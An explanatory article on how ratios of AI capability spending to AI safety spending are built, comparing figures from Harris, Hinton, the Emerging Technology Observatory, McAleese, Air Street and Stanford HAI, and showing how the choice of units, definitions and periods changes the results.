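# Ratios of AI capability spending to AI safety spending: what they count and where they come from

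## The ratios in circulation and how to read them

A capability-to-safety ratio compares the money, people or papers devoted to making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable with those devoted to making it safe. The safety share expresses the same comparison as safety's percentage of the total. Campaigners, scientists and journalists have quoted such figures since at least 2017, mostly to argue that safety gets too little. Commonly quoted shares range from 0.05 to 2 per cent.

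Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave one of the starkest ratios on the podcast *Modern Wisdom* in April 2026, a "2,000-to-1 gap" between the money going into making AI more powerful and the money going into making it "controllable, aligned, or safe". According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he credited the estimate to Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. On 21 April, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, suggested to a Geneva conference by video link that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer. His remark was reported in AFP's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026), which appeared in Digital Journal and Tuoi Tre News (2026).

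The third claim is that safety makes up only 2 per cent of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated this share in *The state of global AI safety research* by counting articles from 2017 to 2022. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) brought the figure to a wider audience.

The three figures need not conflict, even though the largest share is forty times the smallest, because they are shares of different things. Harris was talking about money, Hinton about work, and the Observatory about papers. A data centre costs billions and yields no papers, while a handful of researchers can write many papers on a modest budget, so the safety share of papers could be well above the safety share of money in the same year. Hinton's unit is the least certain. AFP put only "maybe one percent" in quotation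 marks, and "of work on AI" is the agency's paraphrase. Just before it, AFP quotes him complaining that "very few resources" go into the problem, which could mean researchers, computing time or money.

### Capability work and safety work

Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. Some of it is research, such as a new variant of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) or a design that learns from less data. Much of it is scaling up training. Harris described developers using more and more chips to train a model, which then picks up skills nobody set out to teach it, and gave the example of a model that turned out to be able to answer questions in Farsi. By this definition, the chips, the buildings that house them and the engineers who run them can all count as capability spending, though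 not everyone who quotes a ratio includes them.

Safety work is harder to define, and the Emerging Technology Observatory has been unusually open about its definition. It counts research that aims to make deployed AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explaining a system's answers, specifying its goals properly, and alignment, which means making its behaviour fit human values and intentions. It also includes work on bias, monitoring, field testing and user training. The Observatory usually leaves out most work on privacy, philosophical argument about what fairness is, and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime. It also excludes research on indirect harms, such as whether AI might eventually destabilise some governments. It calls this definition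 "broad by design". Others use "safety" far more narrowly, for work on the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, and would not count a paper on biased credit scoring.

A single project can advance both capability and safety. In February 2017, a contributor to the forum thread *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* quoted Russell's comparison with civil engineers, who just talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that stay up. Likewise, if a system that ignores what its users want is simply a bad system, then getting it to do what they want is part of making it work. The Observatory counts research into AI that can cooperate effectively with people as safety research, but a company that sells an AI assistant would pay for the same research to improve its product. Capability work can also improve safety. The Observatory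 concedes that general accuracy bears on robustness, yet it normally excludes papers that only make systems more accurate. Semafor reported a stronger claim, that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect against it. Taken to its limit, that argument would turn nearly any capability budget into a safety budget, which is a reason not to take it that far. Still, somebody has to decide how to classify each mixed project, and two careful people can decide differently.

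### From ratio to share and back

If capability gets R dollars for every dollar that goes to safety, the total is R + 1 dollars and safety has one of them. So:

share = 1 / (ratio + 1)

A ratio of 30 to 1 means that safety receives 3.2 per cent of combined capability and safety spending. Safety's share is about 1 per cent at 100 to 1, 0.1 per cent at 1,000 to 1, and 0.05 per cent at 2,000 to 1. The ratio equals 1 / share − 1, so Hinton's 1 per cent corresponds to 99 to 1 and the Observatory's 2 per cent to 49 to 1.

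The formula assumes that the capability figure excludes safety spending. If the larger number is already a total, such as all spending on AI, the share is one divided by the ratio. This hardly matters for the ratios in circulation (at 100 to 1, the share is 1/100 instead of 1/101), but at 4 to 1 the share is 25 per cent instead of 20 per cent.

It also makes the more important assumption that everything outside safety is capability. The 98 per cent of papers that the Observatory did not classify as safety include the philosophy of fairness, most work on privacy and a good deal of public policy, which hardly anyone would call attempts to make AI more powerful. The 49 to 1 is therefore the ratio of all other papers to safety papers. The ratio of capability papers to safety papers, using the same definition of safety, would be somewhat lower.

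A large ratio is also very sensitive to errors in its smaller number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability gets $100 billion and safety gets $50 million, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. If someone then finds another $50 million of safety spending that the first count missed, the ratio drops to 1,000 to 1. An extra $50 million of capability spending would only move it to 2,001 to 1. The ratio's accuracy therefore depends mostly on the safety figure, which is usually the harder of the two to count.

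Converting a ratio to a percentage does not change the unit, but speakers sometimes change it when they convert. In *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*, the contributor who quoted Russell put funding for AI research at about 100 times funding for AI safety research, then called this "only 1% of the effort". The arithmetic is right, but the unit has changed from funding to effort, and the two shares are equal only if a dollar buys as much effort in AI research as in AI safety research.

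### Five questions to ask of any ratio

1. What counts as safety? Harris has used two different safety sides himself. In DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI*, an article from the DLD Munich conference of 2025, he compared money for scaling AI with money for "making AI safe or defending society", and went on to talk about society's ability to adapt and the loss of millions of jobs. A scheme to help displaced workers could plausibly count there. It would be out of place in his 2026 version, where the safety side is AI that people can control.

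2. What is the safety figure compared with? Candidates include research budgets, investment in AI companies, and capital expenditure, which here mainly means spending on data centres and chips. Take an invented safety figure of $100 million. Against a research budget of $10 billion the ratio is 100 to 1; against $400 billion of data-centre spending it is 4,000 to 1. Neither is a mistake. A speaker who wants to know whether researchers work on the right problems needs the former comparison, and one who cares about the overall direction of the industry may want the latter. Harris named neither in either interview.

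3. Whose money is it? Public money comes from governments and the bodies they fund, private money from companies and investors, and philanthropic money from foundations and individual donors. Trouble starts when the two sides of a ratio draw on different pockets, for example when someone sets philanthropic grants for safety against private investment in capability. Such a ratio leaves out whatever the companies spend on safety themselves, and Semafor noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their ordinary work. That is a convenient thing for a company to say, but a ratio that omits company spending cannot show that it is false. Counts of papers face the same question in another form, since it matters whose papers they are. Semafor gave a safety share of 5 per cent for American authors and 1 per cent for China from the Observatory's data.

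4. Which period does each figure cover? Harris's ratio doubled between the DLD conference of 2025 and the podcast of April 2026. It would be natural to conclude that the imbalance doubled in about a year, but he gave no period for either figure and no data behind them, so he may only have switched from one quotation to another. The Observatory does state its period, and the limits of the figure are easier to see for that. Its articles run from 2017 to 2022, and safety research grew by 315 per cent between those two years, so a single share for the whole span averages over a fast-moving field. It also ends just as ChatGPT reached the public. Semafor's article observed that big technology companies have published fewer papers since then, which makes the number a poor guide to what they do now.

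5. Who counted, and how? Only the Observatory describes a method. Staff at its parent body, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, labelled articles by hand as safety research or not, and the team then trained a classifier to imitate their judgement across the whole English-language collection. The Observatory asks readers to treat the results as estimates. The centre has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety, as Semafor pointed out. A suspicious reader might expect the count to lean towards neglect. The broad definition pushes the other way, though, because it puts more papers in the safety column. Harris was passing on someone else's estimate, and Hinton's "maybe" marks his as a guess. Not everyone who covered Hinton's talk thought the guess worth reporting: Okic, in *Time to apply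 the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*, wrote it up for the United Nations' news service and kept the line about a fast car with no steering wheel, but left out the percentage.

### The main claims side by side

Where the speaker gave a ratio, the safety share in the last column is calculated from it with the formula above. "Unstated" means the speaker did not say whether the money or work was public, private or both.

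| Speaker and source | Date | Wording | Unit | Public, private or both | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum contributor, in *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* | February 2017 | "something like 100 times as much funding" | Money | Unstated | About 1% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | April 2024, for articles from 2017 to 2022 | "only 2% of all research into AI" | Papers | Both (university and company authors) | 2% |
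| Tristan Harris, in DLD | 2025 | "a thousand-to-one gap" | Money | Unstated | About 0.1% |
| Tristan Harris, in The Singju Post | April 2026 | "a 2,000-to-1 gap" | Money | Unstated | About 0.05% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in Digital Journal | 21 April 2026 | "maybe one percent" | Work, in AFP's paraphrase | Unstated | About 1% |

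## How spending on AI safety is counted

Nobody keeps official accounts of AI safety spending, so anyone who wants a figure has to compile one. People who have done this with some care have generally chosen a definition of safety, listed either the funders or the recipient organisations, added up grants or budgets, and then estimated whatever the lists missed.

### Building a total

Most people who estimate AI safety spending define it narrowly. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders updated in January 2025, Stephen McAleese counted research on the risks of advanced AI, especially existential risks (human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent disaster), and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. His definition is much narrower than the Emerging Technology Observatory's, but one reader commented that it was still too broad. The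 reader argued that AI safety is a branch of research, and that campaigning, policy work and computer security belong under a separate heading such as "AI risk mitigation".

Safety spending can be counted either as it leaves the funders or as it reaches the organisations that spend it. A list of funders includes small grants to individual students that a list of organisations would miss, while a list of organisations includes income that never passed through a foundation. Adding the two lists together would count many of the dollars twice. The funders' list is usually easier to make, because many foundations publish their grants, but a few very large grants dominate its total. McAleese puts the median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, at about $257,000 and the mean at $1.67 million. Missing one large grant can therefore distort the total more than missing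 a dozen typical ones.

Adding up funders' spending can count the same money twice, because foundations give to one another. About half of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, comes from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted those transfers from Open Philanthropy's figures.

Multi-year grants are hard to assign to a single year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded a five-year grant of about $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded adds about $11 million to the 2021 total, while spreading it evenly adds about $2.2 million to each of the five years. Metaculus resolved its question *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) at $64.1 million for the year. That total probably includes the Berkeley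 grant, which would make up about a sixth of it.

Some promised grants are never paid. The FTX Future Fund began giving in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese counted about $32 million in AI safety grants from the fund, including only those made up to August, and warned that even this could be too high if the fund left many of them unpaid.

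That leaves the gaps, and the biggest is company spending. Companies do not itemise their safety budgets in a form that anyone could add to a list of grants, so the usual method starts from people:

company safety spending = safety staff × average salary × overhead

McAleese set the overhead multiplier, the ratio of total expenses to wages, at 2 after looking at the tax returns of two non-profit research groups. The ratio was 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 at Redwood Research. A multiplier of 2 is a reasonable compromise for non-profits, but it is probably too low for companies that run large experiments on expensive chips, as McAleese himself thought.

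### The published counts

Seb Farquhar made one of the earliest counts, in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The centre is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and whose donors have paid for much of the field. He put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He counted the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence and, where possible, assigned the spending to the year they did the work. In 2014 almost all of the total came from two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

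Farquhar called the 2017 number "a very loose guess". It left out a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was about to open and the next round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had paid for much of the new academic work. McAleese cites the 2017 estimate as about $9 million, but the Centre for Effective Altruism's page gives $10.5 million.

Farquhar's definition of AI safety spending included the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and which he thought might account for more than a tenth of the 2017 total. He excluded mainstream computer science on verifying, auditing or controlling software, unless the people doing it thought of it as AI safety. The relevance of the mainstream work was hard to judge, and its budgets were hard to find.

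He also noticed that pay distorts the total. He used a very rough figure of $300,000 for each company researcher, including overheads and computing. A researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would count for about ten times as much in his total, even if the work stayed the same. Several leading researchers had just made such a move, to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The field grew in those years, but by less than its spending did.

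The next widely quoted number comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the same movement. Hilton wrote in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that around $50 million was spent on reducing "the worst risks from AI" in 2020, while billions were spent on advancing capabilities. The summary doesn't break down the $50 million. Hilton states that the figure covers only existential safety, leaving out AI ethics and more ordinary safety problems. His count of people also excludes anyone still training for a career in the field and the time he spent writing about it.

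McAleese lists two other estimates that can be compared with Hilton's $50 million. An earlier 80,000 Hours article estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Hilton's figure is slightly above the 2019 estimate and at the top of Ord's range. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the 2019 estimate came from Open Philanthropy's grants database and the others may have relied on the same grants, in which case all three would miss the same spending. The $50 million is probably best read as a fair guess at what effective altruists gave and a lower bound on what the world spent.

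McAleese's own count is more useful, because he shows the parts. For 2023 they were as follows.

| Part | Amount | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | Published grants |
| Four AI companies | $32 million | Estimate from staff numbers |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $30 million | Published grants |
| Universities | $11 million | $1 million guess plus $10 million from the US National Science Foundation |
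| AI safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $10 million | Announcement |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | $10 million | Announcement |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | Share of published grants |
| Individual donors, including members of Giving What We Can | $2 million | Guess |

Together these come to about $145 million, of which $80 million is foundations' published grants. The sum is rough, partly because the two announced funds might take years to pay out. The science foundation's $10 million is also half of a two-year, $20 million programme to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, so a little of the money may be counted twice. McAleese also mentions £100 million that the British government had promised to a new AI taskforce, but leaves it out of his summary of other sources.

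People who reuse the total have to decide how to treat each of these, and they decide differently. One reader of McAleese's overview made a table from it and a few other sources, and first gave the total as $169 million. Another reader pointed out that it should be $189 million. The $20 million error was small compared with the sums AI companies raise, but it was more than a tenth of the total.

The overview's chart also leaves out the largest gift, a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. The donation was several times the total for 2023. Leaving it out was sensible, since a gift to an organisation is not yet spending on safety. One commenter expected the institute to spend far less than $30 million in 2024. Counting gifts in the year donors made them would give a very large total for 2021.

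Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) adds up spending by organisations instead of funders. The yearly report, from the investment firm Air Street Capital, puts the combined 2025 spending of the 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, an average of about $12 million each. It compares this total with what frontier labs, the companies with the most advanced models, "burn in a day", which implies that the labs spend more than $48 billion a year.

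The $133 million covers much less than the comparison suggests. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) refers to "external" safety organisations, so the labs' own safety teams are not counted as safety spending. The figure also leaves out organisations outside the United States and smaller American ones. It was a projection, since Air Street published it in October, before the year was over. It is a reasonable estimate of what the leading independent American groups had available to spend, but people who shorten it to "AI safety gets $133 million" wrongly present it as the total for the field. The launch essay by Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, gives no new total.

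The most recent count is again based on funders, and it is far higher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's donations to AI safety in 2025 at about $400 million. The figures for all the funders it lists total roughly $550 million for that year, before removing overlaps between them, and the compiler's expectations for 2026 total about $1.8 billion.

One foundation's grants could total three times what the 11 major American organisations spent because grants can cover several years, while a budget covers one. Grants also go to universities, individuals, foreign groups and smaller organisations, none of which Air Street's total would include. The definitions may differ as well. For Coefficient Giving, the bulletin's compiler used the public grants of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, and did not know the size of the private grants.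 McAleese put the same foundation's giving at $46 million in 2023. A ninefold rise in two years is possible, since Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser in the field, says it more than doubled the money it directed between 2024 and 2025, but some of the rise probably comes from counting more kinds of grants.

The 2026 figures are even less certain. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubles that increase to get about $350 million for the whole year. The compiler estimates another $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some of that work would not meet McAleese's definition. It is also unclear whether a gift funded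 by OpenAI shares counts as philanthropic or private money. Even if the forecasts are double the true amounts, ratios that still divide by $50 million or $133 million use a badly outdated safety figure.

### The $250 million figure

TipRanks' *'It's Not a Question of If'*, a 2025 article on a website for stock investors, put AI safety funding at $250 million in 2024, about 0.4 per cent of the $67 billion it reported for AI development. The article does not attribute these figures to anyone, though a hurried reader might take them for Geoffrey Hinton's because it begins with an interview in which he accused technology companies of neglecting safety.

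No earlier publication of the $250 million figure has been found. The closest match is a table in the EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, which puts "global safety research" at $250 million to $400 million, with medium confidence. The low end is the same, but there is no evidence that TipRanks took its figure from this table. The table also lists spending on internal safety teams as undisclosed, so even if it were the source, it would not show how much company money the $250 million includes.

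The amount is believable. The British taskforce's £100 million (around $127 million) and the $145 million in McAleese's components for 2023 add up to about $270 million, and someone could easily have done a similar sum for 2024 and rounded it. But that would be a strange total, because it would mix one year's grants with a government commitment that need not all fall in the same year.

The scope of TipRanks' $250 million figure is a bigger problem than the amount. The article narrowly defines AI safety as the effort to stop AI systems from doing "something catastrophic", but its examples of companies with a stake in safe AI include Nvidia's work on self-driving cars, IBM's automation tools for regulated industries, and a product that removes personal details from what people type into chatbots. If those count, $250 million is almost certainly far too low. If they don't, the examples fall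 outside the field the figure is meant to cover. The article doesn't list what it counted, so the figure can serve only as a rough guess at spending on narrowly defined safety work outside the companies.

### What most counts leave out

Company safety teams are the largest omission from most of these totals. McAleese estimated spending on them by taking staff numbers from LinkedIn and guessing the size of the safety teams: 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a small London company. He put the full cost of each person at $300,000 to $600,000 a year, depending on the company. Multiplying these costs by the smallest team sizes gives a total of $12.5 million a year, and using the largest gives $48.5 million. His model, which treated the inputs as ranges and combined them, gave $32 million, with a likely range of $19 million to $54 million.

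That range reflects the uncertainty about his inputs at the time, but not later changes to them. Anthropic had 164 employees in his data, and the industry has grown enormously since then. Suppose the big companies now employ a total of 500 safety researchers, an invented number, at $600,000 each. That would come to $300 million, more than twice everything in the 2023 count, and would still exclude most of the computing power used in large experiments.

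In the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, Hinton says that philanthropists fund most AI safety work, and that 99 per cent of corporate investment goes into making models smarter and one per cent into safety. These claims are hard to reconcile. The first fits McAleese's breakdown for 2023, in which foundations spent more than twice as much as companies. But if companies supplied the $67 billion in the TipRanks article and put one per cent of it into safety, they spent $670 million, well above any philanthropic total for 2024 or earlier. On those numbers, either at least one claim is wrong or companies and philanthropists mean different things by safety. The second explanation is quite likely, since a company can reasonably describe spam filters, content moderation and security as safety work.

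University research is the next gap, and its estimated size depends mostly on which academics are counted. McAleese's lower estimate was $220,000 a year, which covers only academics in the effective altruism movement. His upper estimate, $64 million, is almost 300 times as large and includes work by other academics. He settled on about $1 million, plus the science foundation's programme, because he believed donors such as Open Philanthropy were already paying for most of the academic groups he would count.

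He also cites a rough calculation that points the other way. Universities do a great deal of work on robustness, on making systems' decisions easier to inspect, and on teaching systems to learn without dangerous mistakes. According to the calculation, academia contributes about as much as effective altruists do, even after a steep discount for work that bears only indirectly on advanced AI. The result depends on the size of the discount, which nobody has a good way to measure. Someone worried mainly about AI escaping human control might value a paper on image classifiers and bad weather at a hundredth of a paper on deceptive models, while an engineer who builds driverless cars would do the reverse.

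Grants that cover more than safety make counting harder. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI. The money covers "responsible and trustworthy AI" as well as health, defence, agriculture, the creative industries and other areas. A strict count would exclude all of it, and a more generous one that included a fraction would have to guess what several hundred doctoral students will work on. Government institutes that test AI models are easier to add because their budgets are public, but most counts of philanthropic money leave them out as well.

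### One technique, three totals

The total for AI safety spending can depend heavily on whether it includes training on human feedback. In this method, a model writes several answers to the same request, and raters choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot becomes more useful when raters reward clear and accurate answers, and less harmful when they mark down instructions for making a weapon. The same raters, engineers and chips can serve both purposes, so the company's accounts may not separate the spending on each.

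McAleese lists the technique among companies' contributions to AI safety and credits OpenAI with inventing it. However, his $32 million estimate covers only the cost of safety teams, not the cost of paying raters and retraining commercial chatbots.

This example starts from the 2023 safety figure of $145 million and assumes that companies have research budgets of $10 billion, of which $200 million goes to human feedback. The $10 billion and $200 million are invented, and the example assumes that none of the $200 million is already in the safety figure.

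| Treatment of human feedback | Safety figure | Capability figure | Capability-to-safety ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capability | $145 million | $10 billion | 69 to 1 | 1.4% |
| Half and half | $245 million | $9.9 billion | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| All safety | $345 million | $9.8 billion | 28 to 1 | 3.4% |

From the first row to the last, the safety figure more than doubles and the capability figure falls by only 2 per cent, although no one spends more money.

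Which row is right depends on what the ratio is for. One test excludes work that a company would have paid for even with no concern about safety. This mostly rules out human feedback, because a chatbot that ignores its users' wishes is hard to sell. A commenter on McAleese's overview applied the same reasoning to other research that companies fund, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), arguing that more useful AI needs at least some steering. The commenter also suspected that such work might raise the risk of catastrophe. Another test counts work by what it does, whatever the motive. Under this test, human feedback can count as safety spending even though it helps sell chatbots, just as good brakes count as road safety spending even though they help sell cars.

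The motive test suits arguments about neglect because it identifies work that markets will not fund by themselves. The effect test suits claims about how much effort goes into making AI safe. It is a mistake to present a total based on the motive test as everything spent on making AI safe, because that claim calls for the effect test.

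## How spending on AI capability is counted

Figures for capability spending cover different things, although it looks easier to count than safety spending because companies announce their fundraising and building plans. A ratio might use investment in AI companies, developers' research budgets, the cost of data centres, or analysts' forecasts of AI sales. For 2025, reasonable figures range from about $12 billion to more than $580 billion. Research budgets come closest to what a ratio is supposed to measure, but they are the hardest to find.

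### Investment in AI companies

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives two totals for investment in AI. Private investment, such as venture capital and private equity, came to $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, up from $151.5 billion in 2024. Corporate investment came to $581.7 billion, up from $253.0 billion. The second total includes private investment as well as mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings of shares. Both totals come from a database of deals run by the data company Quid.

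Acquisitions made up $214.4 billion of the corporate total in 2025. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners, and the purchase itself adds no AI researchers or chips. Any further research the buyer funds is separate spending. In one 2025 deal, OpenAI bought IO, a start-up founded by the designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion to develop consumer devices, which has little to do with making models more capable.

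Private investment is a better capability figure, but it still measures money raised rather than spent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). A ratio that treats a funding round as capability spending counts the money before the company has decided how to use it, and some of it may eventually pay for safety research.

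Much of the money also goes to companies that apply AI instead of advancing it. Medical and healthcare companies received $11.8 billion of the 2025 private total, and financial technology companies received $6.5 billion. The largest category, at $143.2 billion, is "AI infrastructure, models, research and governance". It is the closest figure in the data to capability spending, but using it as one would count governance companies as capability. Stanford HAI warns that the category does not precisely measure any one of the things in its name.

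Investment data also leave out research that large companies pay for from their own profits. The private total excludes Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

TipRanks says the world "poured" $67 billion into AI development in 2024, which matches none of these totals. It is less than half of that year's global private investment and about a quarter of the corporate total. American private investment alone was about $110 billion, working back from Stanford HAI's growth rate. The gap would make sense if the TipRanks figure came from an older or narrower count.

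### What developers spend on research

The largest research cost is computing, often called compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that developers own or rent. Developers use it to train models and run experiments, but also for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests. A company's total computing bill therefore includes more than research.

Stanford HAI's report uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to break down two companies' computing bills for 2025. OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development and $8 billion on inference, which means running models. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. A ratio that used the whole bill would therefore count $10.7 billion for running models, nearly as much as the $12.4 billion for improving them.

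Research spending covers much more than training the models that companies release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. A capability figure based only on the cost of training a well-known model therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing it.

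These figures are estimates from press reports, and they don't always agree. Epoch AI estimates $5 billion for OpenAI, but the reports it lists give $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, the latter spread over several years. The $1 billion gap may be because Epoch AI treats the spread-out cost differently.

Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on reporting by the news site The Information. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus, which companies publish before selling shares to the public. It lists an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, which implies expenses of about $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Epoch AI started from a measure of losses that leaves out some costs, so the gap doesn't prove that its $4.1 billion figure for research computing is wrong, but it suggests treating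 that figure as approximate.

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its prospectus reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that. After allowing up to $640 million for free users, the article estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If the second half of the year matched the first, Anthropic alone would spend almost as much on these in 2026 as it and OpenAI together spent on research computing in 2025.

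The $12.4 billion for 2025 excludes researchers' salaries and all spending by Google, Meta and every other developer. It includes any computing the two companies used for safety research, which outsiders cannot separate out. It is the best available figure for research spending, but it covers only part of the industry.

### Data centres and chips

Counts based on capital expenditure are much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion that year.

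A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $410 billion the four companies spent would have paid for about eleven of these.

The $410 billion is the companies' total capital spending, so it includes Amazon's warehouses and servers for ordinary cloud storage. AI data centres are used both to train models and to run them for customers. Chips also last for several years, while a safety organisation's annual budget mostly pays for one year of people's work. Capital expenditure is a reasonable measure of how much the industry is investing in AI, but a poor measure of how much it spends on making AI more capable.

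Cloud companies' capital expenditure overlaps with AI developers' costs. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing, so a chip that Amazon buys appears first in Amazon's capital expenditure and then, through the rent, in a developer's costs. Investment can add another overlap. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Money from Amazon can therefore count as investment in Anthropic, return to Amazon as payment for computing, and then help pay for a new data centre. Adding investment, computing and capital expenditure to get "total AI spending" would count that money three times.

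### Market forecasts

Forecasts of market size produce the most dramatic numbers. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, expects the AI market to grow 25-fold, from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. The larger number, which appears in the headline of UNCTAD's *AI market projected to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033*, could easily be used as the capability side of a ratio.

Market size is the wrong measure of spending on AI capability. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* defines it as the revenue from selling products and services, so an insurance company that pays for a chatbot adds to the AI market without doing any AI research. UNCTAD took its estimates from various market research reports, and it warns that its totals for the wider set of technologies it covers may include some double counting because the technologies overlap.

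Revenue and research spending can also grow at very different rates. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, and it spent at least $1.2 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. In the same period a year later, its revenue had grown 14-fold to $16.3 billion, while that spending had grown about fivefold to at least $5.9 billion. A ratio that counts revenue as capability spending would have risen almost three times as much as one that counts research computing.

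UNCTAD treats investment separately, quoting a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI-related investment would double between 2022 and 2025, to $200 billion. That would be a better figure for capability spending than the market forecast, but it was still a forecast, and Stanford HAI later counted far more private investment for 2025.

### One safety figure, several ratios

For safety spending, the table uses the $250 million that TipRanks reported for 2024 and Air Street's $133 million for 2025, which covers 11 American safety organisations outside the big AI companies. Within each year, only the capability figure changes.

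| Year | Safety figure | Capability figure | Capability-to-safety ratio | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 million | $67 billion, "AI development" in TipRanks | 268 to 1 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | $250 million | $151.5 billion, private investment | 606 to 1 | 0.16% |
| 2024 | $250 million | $253.0 billion, corporate investment | 1,012 to 1 | 0.10% |
| 2025 | $133 million | $12.4 billion, research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | 93 to 1 | 1.1% |
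| 2025 | $133 million | $344.7 billion, private investment | About 2,600 to 1 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | $133 million | $410 billion, capital expenditure of four companies | About 3,100 to 1 | 0.03% |
| 2025 | $133 million | $581.7 billion, corporate investment | About 4,400 to 1 | 0.02% |

Based on the 2024 rows, the TipRanks ratio would have more than doubled if its writer had used Stanford HAI's total for private investment, and nearly quadrupled if the writer had used corporate investment.

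The share in the research row is about 1 per cent, close to Geoffrey Hinton's guess. This is probably a coincidence, because Hinton was talking about work on AI in general, while the row compares the budgets of independent American groups with the computing bills of two companies.

The same row is also the most sensitive to safety work inside companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the $12.4 billion went to safety experiments. Counting that $248 million as safety spending would raise the safety figure to $381 million and lower the ratio to about 32 to 1. The same change in the capital expenditure row would lower the ratio from about 3,100 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1. The proportional fall is the same, but people would react quite differently, because 32 to 1 sounds like an ordinary research budget while 1,100 to 1 still sounds like neglect.

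Capital expenditure can also be adjusted to exclude chips that serve customers. If half of the $410 billion went on those chips, the rest would give a ratio of about 1,500 to 1. Inference made up roughly half of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025, but nobody has shown that the same share holds for the four companies' data centres. The remaining half would also still include spending on warehouses.

### Errors of period

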